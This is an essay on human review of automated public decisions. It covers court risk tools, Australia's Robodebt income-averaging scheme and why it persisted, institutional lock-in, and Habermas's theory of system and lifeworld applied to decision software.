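But in other courts, human overrides can improve the result because the tool is worse than the judges using it. In the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment about 70 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations did not make significantly more or fewer mistakes than those who did not. A later analysis found that the tool's recommendations alone would have been harsher than necessary and misclassified more defendants than the judges did.

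Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges rely too much on such tools, and in Virginia the influence of risk scores on sentencing declined over time. This fits poorly with the research on automation bias, but judges are unusual reviewers because they have high status and secure jobs and seldom need a supervisor's permission to disagree with a score. Junior caseworkers may therefore defer more readily than the evidence from courtrooms suggests.

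### When review helps

Reviewers are most useful when they have relevant information that is missing from the software's data. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff take calls reporting possible neglect or abuse and decide which families to investigate, with the help of a risk score calculated from official records. They also know what the caller said. A study that Lee and colleagues cite found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it misstated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Another found that staff decisions reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children to 9 percentage points, from the 20 that following the algorithm alone would have produced. A narrower gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better, but the first study shows that people can recognise bad scores in real work.

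Additional information helps reviewers only if they can tell what matters. A study of 62 bail judges, also in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that an institution should find out which of its reviewers improve on the software before giving them all the same freedom to override it.

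Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. In one laboratory comparison with COMPAS, lay people predicted reoffending fairly well, but they were told after each answer whether it was right. In studies without this feedback, people were considerably less accurate. Most caseworkers also lack this feedback, because a claimant they wrongly refuse may give up.

The order of work can also matter. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion, which protects them from anchoring on it. This takes longer, so the benefits office could do it for only some of its cases. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed avoided some review work by setting limits on an agent before it started and agreeing on a plan with it, which prevented errors that someone would otherwise have had to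 find.

Even a little review can be valuable if somebody uses it to find the causes of errors. Suppose 100 of the benefits office's 300 daily errors come from one rule, which treats a blank income field as a failure to prove low income. A random check of 840 cases would find about eight of them. If the reviewers only override those eight, the other 92 claimants lose their money, and about 100 more lose theirs the next day. Reporting the pattern to someone who can change the rule would stop all errors of this type. De Troya and colleagues warn that the Dutch city may deal with complaints about Avola one at a time. If it does, eight caseworkers could each correct one such error without anyone noticing the shared cause.

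## Why institutions keep automated systems that work badly

From 2016, an Australian tribunal found the same error in hundreds of welfare debts, but the department that raised them kept making the error until November 2019. The debts came from Robodebt, a scheme that compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with tax records and demanded repayment where they did not match. The former judge Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry into how the scheme began and why it lasted. Holmes called it "neither fair nor legal" in her overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

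### Income averaging

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. The tax office's figures came from employers and often covered a whole year. Robodebt divided each figure equally among the fortnights it covered.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefit, but the program attributes A$13,000 of income to that period.

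Suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut each payment by A$425, so over 13 fortnights the program calculates a debt of A$5,525, to which the department could add a 10 per cent penalty. Averaging also makes her income in the first half of the year A$13,000 too low, but she received no benefit then, so nothing offsets the debt. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the calculation would have been right. The errors therefore fell on people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

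Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide exact payment details. They sometimes used income averages, often with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt applied averages automatically to anyone who did not supply other evidence that the department accepted. It also applied them to people who logged in and confirmed that the annual figure was correct, without warning them that confirming it could create a debt.

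### How correction failed

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised the scheme in 2014. Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 Human Services told two ministers about the advice that the law would have to change. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was necessary. They did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would assess income as before.

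How far officials intended to deceive is disputed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, deliberately misled Social Services officials by saying the scheme would not use averaging. But the investigators accepted that two of his colleagues honestly saw no difference in principle between automatic averaging and the earlier, occasional use of it. They also found that the compliance staff were profoundly ignorant of social security law and had too little time to develop the scheme. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, took 51 proposals to the cabinet's budget committee, whose members mostly read the finance department's summaries. He had the authority to stop the scheme, but he had little time to examine it and had received a misleading account of what it did.

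The May 2015 Budget included A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from the package containing Robodebt. Most of this was to come from 866,857 discrepancies in three years of records. That was about 289,000 for each year, more than 14 times the number officials had been reviewing by hand. The savings were possible only if officials looked at very few of these cases. The forecast also depended on the remaining files containing large debts, but the Royal Commission pointed out that officials had probably already recovered most of the money by checking the worst 20,000 each year.

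In a pilot later in 2015, only about 40 per cent of the people contacted responded, which should have been a warning. According to extracts from the inquiry's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, this meant that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews could end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Human Services nevertheless launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notifications a week. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the system.

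The scheme left recipients to find the errors. They had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, though the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. If a recipient did nothing, the department could deduct the money from her benefit or take her tax refund.

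The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017, after heavy press criticism. Social Services obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer, who said averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. Officials gave the Ombudsman this advice. They produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed them, and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report whenever anyone questioned whether Robodebt was legal, so the investigation protected the scheme.

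Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. The minister Bill Shorten gave a figure of 424 adverse cases in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

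Human Services could have appealed these rulings or stopped averaging. Instead it corrected the debts of the people who had appealed and continued to average everyone else's income. An appeal would have moved the dispute from the tribunal's first tier, where decisions were unpublished, to its second, where hearings and decisions were public. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that the branch's 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is fewer than one decision per person a week. The staff had other work, but somebody could at least have sorted the decisions by the reason the department lost.

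The departments treated even deaths as separate cases. The inquiry learned of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. Extracts in Self Employed Australia show that some deaths may have led to a review of the person's file, but none led to a substantive review of the scheme.

### What ended Robodebt

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued the government in the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging had no legal basis in Masterton's case. Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method, but it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady.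 The government then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaging alone had not established her debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts this way.

The court succeeded where the tribunal had failed partly because its proceedings were public and the government could not treat its rulings on the law as applying to only one person. But someone had to bring a case first, and a recipient who accepted a corrected debt had little reason to keep litigating.

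In May 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. The cancelled debts alone exceeded the A$1.7 billion that the original package was meant to save. The government settled a class action that November and, according to LSJ, paid almost A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

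Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the inquiry had referred to it, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge appointed in December 2024 to reconsider that decision, concluded that an investigation was in the public interest.

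In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson, a former Social Services official, had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

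Newer systems are still compared to Robodebt. Báo Mới's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that in November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, warned of another Robodebt, citing the aged care assessment tool. Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, finds the comparison inexact because an assessor still interviews each applicant.

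### Why leaving can cost more than staying

Dishonesty partly explains why Robodebt survived, but honest institutions can also become locked in. Lock-in occurs when leaving a system would be a greater burden on an institution than keeping it, even if the system works badly.

One reason is that the institution has already spent the savings. Suppose a council replaces £2 million worth of assessors with software and uses the money to repair roads. If the software proves unreliable, the council must find another £2 million to bring the assessors back. Robodebt's managers faced this problem in March 2017. Human Services had hired the consultancy PwC for A$853,859 to review its compliance work, but the review's scope did not include whether averaging produced accurate debts. A PwC partner told a colleague that the department expected to fall well short of its savings targets and seemed "desperate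 to stem the bleeding". On the same day, a Human Services manager wrote that his superior wanted to know "how we can increase revenue while minimising outlays". These e-mails, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission published, show that officials were concerned mainly that the scheme was recovering too little money, even though it was producing wrong debts.

An institution may also lose the people who could do the work without the software. If an office has 100 experienced officials and 12 per cent of those remaining leave each year without being replaced, it has about 53 after five years and 28 after ten. To return to manual decisions, those 28 would have to train 72 newcomers while also handling cases. These figures are optimistic, because the officials who stay may also lose skills they no longer use.

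There is some evidence that people become less skilled at a task after they start using automated systems to help with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. Much less is known about office work and everyday decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, say there is almost no systematic research on how repeatedly delegating judgement to language models affects people's capacity to deliberate. Robodebt is weak evidence of lost skill.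 Human Services had to bring in many temporary workers when its online system failed, which shows that it lacked staff but not that the remaining staff had become less skilled.

Dependence on a supplier can make a system even harder to replace. The supplier may be the only organisation that understands the code, and the customer may have built its records and daily routines around the product. The Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon in 2025, more than five years after the court ruling on its errors, because branches could not trade without an accounting system and no replacement was ready. Human Services had no such excuse for continuing Robodebt. It had designed the scheme itself and could have stopped raising averaged debts without stopping benefit payments.

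Managers may not know that a system is failing if they judge it by figures the system produces. Human Services measured Robodebt's success by reviews completed and money saved. Suppose 600 people do not reply to the department's letters, and the program raises debts averaging A$2,000 against them. The department can report 600 completed reviews and A$1.2 million in debts. It would report the same figures even if half of those people owed nothing. A better measure would be the share of debts in a random sample that remained after an official had checked them against payslips.

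Staff knew of problems that these figures did not show. In January 2017 a worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, told a journalist that colleagues had warned of wrong debts and could not check the program's results against evidence people had already provided. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response within 15 minutes but did not address the wrong debts. In 2016, according to the extracts in Self Employed Australia, briefings to the minister had reported record numbers of reviews without mentioning the staff's concerns.

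Fear of liability can discourage managers from finding out whether a system is lawful. If a department concedes that its method is wrong in one case, everyone with a similar debt can ask for a refund. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the department could not use income averaging to decide a person's entitlements. Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it, and Human Services raised debts calculated this way for another 15 months. The records show that officials avoided unwelcome advice, but not always why. They may have feared compensation claims, embarrassment or their ministers. Delay made the eventual bill larger, but an official who stopped the scheme would have had to explain the lost savings immediately, while the refunds would come out of a later budget, perhaps under a different minister. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme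 recommended that officials either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

### When competitors drop human review

Robodebt had no competitor, but a firm may keep a poorly supervised system because its rivals have one. In a simple game that illustrates this, two lenders each decide whether to keep human review of refused loans. Review costs money, and customers cannot easily tell which lender offers it. The table gives each lender's profit, with lender A's first.

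| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A drops review** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps review, A earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. A does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and earn 8 each, though they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither lender can solve it by improving its own judgement, because a manager who restores review alone reduces her firm's profit from 8 to 6.

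A penalty for dropping review can change a lender's decision. With a penalty of 1, a lender still gains by dropping review, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 2.5, a lender does better to keep review if its rival has dropped it (6 against 5.5), but still gains by dropping it if its rival has kept it (10.5 against 10), so one lender would probably keep review and the other would not. Once the penalty exceeds 3, a lender does better to keep review whatever its rival does. But a lender will also consider the chance of being caught. If the regulator detects one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 12 to have the same effect.

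The lenders might also keep review without a regulator if they compete year after year and each expects the other to retaliate for dropping it, much as the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment kept prices high. But each lender would need to know whether the other was still doing review, and a rival's review team is much harder to observe than its prices.

The result depends on the numbers in the table. If customers could recognise careful review and would pay for it, a lender that dropped it while its rival kept it might lose business. Review may also be worth dropping where reviewers introduce more errors than they fix. The game shows how competition can remove a safeguard that both firms would be better off keeping, but not how often this happens. Some writers apply the same reasoning to whole societies.

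### Systems that institutions withdrew

Institutions can abandon automated systems that work badly, as Amsterdam did with a welfare algorithm called Smart Check, according to a 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city wanted the program to choose which benefit applications officials should investigate. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so developers adjusted the weight given to different cases in the training data. The bias in the tests shrank, and in 2023 the city tried the program on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved it that November.

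Amsterdam could stop when its pilot went badly because it had not yet replaced its caseworkers or come to rely on the savings. It had also decided to compare the program's errors across groups and with the caseworkers' own results, so it had evidence that did not come from the program itself. Human Services also ran a pilot of Robodebt, but by then the government had already counted the savings in its Budget, and a bad result threatened those plans.

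England's exam regulator, Ofqual, withdrew a grading algorithm after it had been used. When the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams in 2020, Ofqual used the algorithm, which relied heavily on each school's past results, to adjust teachers' predicted A-level grades. It lowered about 39 per cent of the predicted grades. Students received their results on 13 August, and Ofqual abandoned the adjusted grades four days later, after protests. So many families had learned of the results on the same morning that nobody could treat the complaints as isolated cases. Ofqual could also use the teachers' predictions instead, because it already held them. Those predictions had problems too, and the share of top grades rose sharply that year.

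A lawsuit ended SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies to identify people at higher risk of committing benefit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked, and the government did not appeal. Civil society groups had challenged the law itself, so they did not have to wait for a wrongly accused person with the money and patience to sue. The government also could not end the case by correcting one person's file, as Human Services had tried to do with Masterton's debt.

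These examples do not show how common withdrawal is, because an institution that quietly keeps a bad system attracts less attention. But Amsterdam and Ofqual both already had another way to make the decision when they withdrew their systems. To keep that option, an office must keep paying some officials to decide cases by hand, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive.

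## Habermas on markets and bureaucracies that escape shared norms

Many Robodebt recipients could show that their debts were wrong, but this changed only their individual files, not the method. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had described a similar problem in 1981, in the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*. He argued that markets and state administrations coordinate people through money and orders, so nobody in them has to convince anybody else. He thought this does harm when money and orders take over parts of life that depend on people convincing one another. *Reason and Communication* (Fuchs, 2026) describes a "media dualism" in Habermas's model of society, with language on one side and money and power on the other.

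### Reasons and the lifeworld

Habermas calls it communicative action when people coordinate by reaching an understanding. In one of his examples, an older worker on a building site tells a young newcomer to fetch beer for the morning break. The newcomer could reply that no shop nearby is open, which disputes a fact. He could say that fetching beer isn't his job, which disputes the older man's right to ask. Or he could say that the older man is only testing him, which disputes his sincerity. The older man then has to give a reason or drop the request. If he instead offers €10 or threatens to have the newcomer sacked, he is taking what Habermas calls strategic action, which may get him his beer without convincing the newcomer of anything.

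Neither man mentions most of what makes the request understandable, such as the custom of a morning break or the habit of sending the newest worker. These belong to the lifeworld, the shared background of meanings, norms and relationships that people maintain by talking to each other. People rarely notice this background until part of it is in doubt, as when the new worker is from a country where nobody drinks at work.

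Habermas gives the lifeworld three tasks: passing on culture, holding groups together and forming people who can answer for what they say and do. A grandfather who teaches a girl to bake the family's Christmas bread may do all three, because she learns the recipe, finds her place among her relatives and becomes someone they can rely on. According to Boucher's *Wrong Turn* (2007), Habermas expects failures in these tasks to cause a loss of meaning, weaker solidarity and psychological disorders.

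In this theory, social integration holds people together through norms they share or agreements they reach. System integration does so through the consequences of their actions, intended or not. If frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises and people in Leeds drink less coffee, although they have made no agreement with the growers and may never hear of the frost. Each drinker could explain her own choice and still not know how demand came to match supply. Habermas therefore thought social theory needed both the viewpoint of a participant, who understands reasons, and that of an observer, who can trace such effects.

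### How money and power replace agreement

A steering medium coordinates people's actions without their having to agree on reasons. Habermas developed the idea from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Money is one such medium. A customer with a dripping tap offers a plumber £90, and he comes because of what he can buy with it, whatever he thinks of her tap. Administrative power is another, and it works through orders and the threat of a penalty. A shopkeeper who considers a tax unfair still pays it because the tax office can fine her. Habermas calls such motives "empirical", as Baxter (2002) explains in *System and Lifeworld in Habermas's Theory of Law*. A person has a "rational" motive when she accepts a claim because of the reasons for it.

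Habermas saw advantages in both media because they let people coordinate without first reaching agreement. Once tradition no longer settles what people owe each other, they have more to argue about, and arguments take time and often fail. A city of a million people could not be fed if its residents had to discuss every delivery of flour.

Habermas thought power needed more justification than money. In an ideal exchange, buyer and seller meet as equals and either can walk away, but a person who takes orders is at a disadvantage from the start. The person giving the orders usually claims to serve a common goal, such as public health, and those who must obey need to be able to dispute that claim. An official does not have to justify every order, but the system behind the orders can last only if people accept it as legitimate.

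Jütten (2011), in *The Colonization Thesis*, objects that many exchanges are nothing like this ideal. People who have to sell their labour to live cannot easily walk away from employers, so money needs legitimation too. The objection seems right. Anyone can refuse a £5 coffee, but a tenant who refuses a higher rent has to find another home, perhaps from a landlord who uses the same RealPage software. Habermas's contrast depends on how easily people can refuse, which varies a great deal within markets.

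### How law anchors both

In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, the last part of the book, Habermas argues that enacted law has to anchor money and power in the lifeworld. Private law does this for money. Property law settles what the plumber owns, contract law settles what his customer owes him, and either can go to court. Public law does it for power by creating offices and specifying who may decide what. A benefits officer can refuse a claim because a statute gives her the authority, and the claimant can appeal on the ground that she exceeded it. Through lawsuits and appeals, people can interrupt a payment or an order and demand a justification.

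In the invented heating grant discussed earlier, a pensioner could quote the statute's words "lives alone" in an appeal, but she had nothing to quote for the part of the decision that depended on the council team's rule for blank income fields, because she had no way of knowing that the rule existed.

### From growing complexity to colonisation

Habermas's historical argument begins with small societies where kinship organises almost everything. The same uncle might give a young man work, settle his quarrels and help to arrange his marriage. As societies grow, they need ways to connect strangers. States set up offices separate from kinship, and much later wage labour and consumer markets make households depend on money. Tradition also loses its authority. Habermas counts this as a gain, because people can then question customs and inherited privileges.

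Habermas calls the next step the uncoupling of system and lifeworld. Firms and public offices set their own conditions of membership, so an employee can do her job without sharing her employer's aims. He describes these organisations as "norm-free" and writes that people treat them as "a block of quasi-natural reality", like the weather.

Households deal with the two systems through four roles. As employees, people work for wages, and as consumers they spend them on goods. As clients of the state they pay taxes and receive services, and as citizens they support it in return for political decisions. Each role leaves something out. A carpenter's particular skill becomes a number of hours at a given rate, and a citizen's opinion about a hospital becomes one vote for a party.

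None of this is necessarily harmful. Habermas speaks of "colonisation" only when money and power take over the lifeworld's three tasks, which depend on people understanding one another. A family loses little when it buys bread instead of baking it. But a court that orders a father to see his son every second Saturday can secure the visits without making the boy trust his father. Similarly, a school that pays pupils for each book may get more books read without anyone coming to enjoy reading. Habermas concludes that handing a task over to money or power does damage when people cannot do so "painlessly", as they sometimes can with the production of goods.

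Habermas also proposed an explanation for why the systems expand. Governments can contain a recession in the economy or a planning failure in the state by shifting the burden onto households. This keeps institutions stable and supported, but it leaves people alienated and with a weaker sense of who they are. He called this a conjecture for researchers to test in particular areas of life.

Habermas's claim is hard to test because he defines the damage by how well the lifeworld functions. Jütten points out that a malfunction in society does not necessarily wrong anyone, and that Habermas never explains how the people affected would recognise the wrong. Jütten suggests asking which legitimate expectations an arrangement disappoints. In his account, employees accepted wage labour because pay rises, pensions and job security met their expectations, and they might stop accepting it if these disappeared.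 His version is easier to investigate because a researcher can ask people what they expected and examine whether those expectations were justified.

### Welfare law

Habermas's main example of colonisation was the welfare state. He discusses it in only a few pages near the end of the book, but Scheuerman, in *Capitalism Law Social Criticism*, argues that it plays a major role in the whole. Habermas describes several historical waves in which formal law spread into social life. The first waves secured property and contracts, bound the state to its own laws and gave citizens political rights. Welfare law then gave people a right to an income when they were old, ill or out of work. Habermas considered this historical progress, but he thought it had a drawback, because an office can grant the right only by treating a person's life as an administrative case.

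Suppose a 58-year-old bus driver injures his back and loses his job a few months after his wife's death. If a friend asked how he was, he would talk about all of this and about the evenings, which are the worst part. The benefit form covers his contributions, his savings and how far he can walk. An official checks his answers against the conditions in the statute and approves a payment, which helps with the rent but not with the evenings. Baxter quotes Habermas as writing that the state's bureaucratic structure requires "a centralized and computerized handling of social exigencies by large, distant organizations".

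Habermas thought that this treatment changed how claimants saw themselves and made communities less ready to help their members. If the state also offered therapy to the driver, it would be using a bureaucracy to make him independent, which Habermas considered a contradiction. He similarly feared that legal procedure in schools and family courts would displace the conversations that teaching and upbringing depend on.

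Habermas's argument did not depend on computers, since a clerk with a paper form would also have left out the evenings. The supporting evidence is also weak. Baxter noted in 2002 that the research Habermas had used was dated and aimed more at a German than an American audience. Benefits may make neighbours less helpful, but only research could show how much. Relying on neighbours also has a drawback, because the driver would have to stay on good terms with whoever was feeding him.

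Habermas distinguished law as an institution from law as a medium to explain how law could both protect people and do this damage. People expect law as an institution, such as criminal law or basic rights, to be justified in substance. Law as a medium consists of the technical rules that organise markets and offices, and for these he thought correct procedure was enough. The distinction does not suit welfare rules very well, because a technical-looking income threshold can determine who can afford to heat their home. Habermas later gave it up.

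### Norms in the office and power in the family

During the 1980s several of Habermas's colleagues objected that no organisation is free of norms. The philosopher Thomas McCarthy, who had translated *The Theory of Communicative Action* into English, argued that officials constantly interpret, negotiate and bend formal rules, so an office depends partly on the kind of understanding that Habermas had placed outside it. The sociologist Hans Joas thought one could explain unintended consequences without treating society as a system.

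In *The Critique of Power*, Honneth finds two models of social change in Habermas's writings. In one, technical systems and everyday communication develop independently. In the other, social groups fight over how to interpret norms and who should hold power. Honneth objects that Habermas prefers the first model in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). That model makes an administration look like a machine, even though the administration's rules partly result from earlier fights that people could reopen.

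Baxter calls the claim that the lifeworld has become irrelevant to these systems "plainly false", because laws and company rules are norms too, even if not moral ones. Boucher adds that the business company could not have developed without accepted ideas about contracts and who may act for whom.

Robodebt supports the critics, because the departments had norms and some officials disregarded them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found two officials corrupt for misleading others, a finding it could make only because officials have a duty not to mislead.

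In 1986 Habermas agreed with his critics that firms and offices depend on conversation and norms, but said he had meant only that these do not ultimately hold the economy or the administration together. He had already acknowledged in the book that an informal organisation lies beneath every formal one. In his last major work, which Fuchs quotes, he still described systems as anchored in the lifeworld even when they extend beyond its horizon. His 1986 reply is reasonable, but it turns a difference in kind into one of degree. If reasons have some effect inside an office, it matters which working arrangements strengthen that effect.

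In 1985 the American philosopher Nancy Fraser made the opposite objection, that Habermas had left power and labour out of the family. He assigned upbringing to the lifeworld and paid work to the economy. Fraser replied that family members also work, control money and give orders, and that women do most of the unpaid work. A mother teaches her child to speak and also feeds it, so her work belongs to both sides of his division. Under his scheme, paid child care could count as a disturbance, while a mother's unpaid care would look healthy. A welfare benefit may also free a woman from a husband who controls the household's money, even if the benefits office then treats her as a case.

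Habermas's account of the family shows why Fraser objected. He describes middle-class families as increasingly egalitarian and as facing the demands of the economy and the administration "from outside". In his 1986 reply, he denied ever thinking that the lifeworld was free of power. But accepting that power exists there weakens his contrast between lifeworld and system, because a wife may have to give in to her husband without hearing a reason, just as an employee may have to give in to her manager.

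### Law as a link between public argument and administration

Habermas revised his view of law in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). The "facts" in the title include the state's power to enforce a law whether or not people like it. But laws are also presented as deserving obedience, and Habermas thought that only public argument could support that claim in a society without a common religion or tradition. Jütten notes that Habermas no longer believed welfare law necessarily takes away freedom while granting it.

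The book describes how public argument can reach an administration. The argument starts in the public sphere, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* places outside the state, the economy and the family. For example, parents near a busy road notice that many of their children have asthma. They form an association, a newspaper takes up the story, and parliament eventually passes a limit on exhaust fumes. An agency then has to enforce the limit, and the parents can sue if it does not. Habermas calls the force of convictions formed in such debates "communicative power". Law turns it into administrative power, such as the agency's authority to fine a bus company that exceeds the limit.

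A statute often leaves an agency to choose between competing goals. Habermas thought the agency was in effect making law when it did so, and he wanted it to justify its choices through procedures such as hearings or the participation of those affected. Programming a statute is a good example of this, though he did not have software in mind. Under his proposal, the team that set the heating grant's £1,100 threshold and its rule for blank fields would have had to explain both before launch to people who might lose the grant.

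He also responded to feminist criticism in this book. Laws meant to protect women can reinforce old roles when officials alone decide which differences between men and women matter, so he argued that women had to help define those differences.

Baxter considers the new model an improvement but thinks it cannot be reconciled with the older one, which Habermas never formally withdrew. If statutes and hearings can carry reasons into an administration, it isn't closed to reasons. Boucher finds Habermas's programme too timid, because the public may influence officials but gets no share in their decisions. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued with Habermas for decades, doubted that public argument could steer an administration at all. Robodebt shows that even where the law provides a way for arguments to reach an administration, an argument may get no further than one person's file.

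### Whether software is a new steering medium

Some writers treat algorithms as a new stage of colonisation. *The Third Wave of Systemic Colonization* argues that digital platforms have started this stage by automatically manipulating interactions and continuously extracting data. Fuchs applies Habermas's concept to online reputation systems, AI-generated posts and targeted advertising. These arguments may be right even if software only extends the reach of money and power. Software would count as a third steering medium only if it had the features Habermas found in those two.

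| | Money | Administrative power | Decision software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people comply | They gain something they want | They avoid a penalty | The institution behind it can pay, refuse or punish |
| Whether anyone can count it | Yes, exactly | No | Scores can be counted, but differ from system to system |
| Whether its holder can save it or pass it on | Yes | Hardly, since it belongs to an office | A person cannot spend or give away a score |
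| What anchors it | Property and contract law | Public law and continuing legitimacy | The law that governs the institution's money or power |

By these criteria, decision software is usually an instrument of money or power. A credit score comes closest to being a medium of its own. Habermas did not count influence, which includes professional reputation, as a steering medium, partly because it cannot be measured or stored like money. Credit reference agencies do measure and store one kind of reputation. But the plumber whose bank refused her a van loan could not have lent her brother a good score, and the score mattered to her only because the bank had money to lend.

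Software, however, changes how power works. Money and orders both act on people who can refuse. A clerk whose manager tells her to cancel a thousand pensions may ask why, delay or call a journalist, so the manager has some reason to convince her. If a program cancels the pensions, the manager doesn't have to convince or threaten anyone. Habermas's account of power assumes that subordinates need a motive to comply, so it misses how much an institution gains when it no longer needs their cooperation.

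Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds* that people can have only instrumental dealings with a chatbot, because it produces probable sentences without understanding them, cannot be sincere and does not assert the same things consistently. They expect people to find conversations with each other harder as chatbots take up more of everyday talk. For example, a chatbot companion can be tailored to its user's preferences, while a human partner has their own. They want to limit chatbots to clearly defined instrumental uses.

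Part of Martineau and colleagues' argument would hold even for a chatbot that understood every word, because in Habermas's theory a speaker who makes a claim also undertakes to defend it if asked. When Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a bereavement discount, the airline had to answer for the statement. Martineau and colleagues also predict that chatbot users will become worse at talking to each other. They base this on Habermas's theory and the properties of the software, and only studies that followed users over time could confirm it. Some people may also use a chatbot to understand an official letter and write a better appeal, which would help them demand reasons from an office.

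### The Australian care assessment as a test

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets funding levels for older people's home care, is a good test of the theory because it combines a conversation with a calculation. During the visit, an applicant can explain that she manages the stairs in the morning but not at night, and the assessor can ask what happens at night. Once the answers are in the system, her reasons matter only if they show that an answer is wrong. Habermas's distinction is more precise than a general complaint about machines because it identifies this as the point where an administrative rule replaces discussion.

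Habermas's claim that power needs continuing legitimation also fits the dispute. The minister relied on the Aged Care Rules but also defended them as consistent, which is a reason an applicant could accept or contest. But the Rules left out part of the formula, so they gave the funding level legal force without giving the public the information needed to judge it.

Colonisation fits this case less well, because dividing a public budget among applicants was an administrative task before the tool existed, and taking discretion away from assessors moved power from one part of the administration to another. The term would fit better if families learned to describe a mother in the questionnaire's categories, or if assessors stopped listening to anything they could not enter. A researcher would have to sit in on assessments and interview families to find out whether either of these happens.

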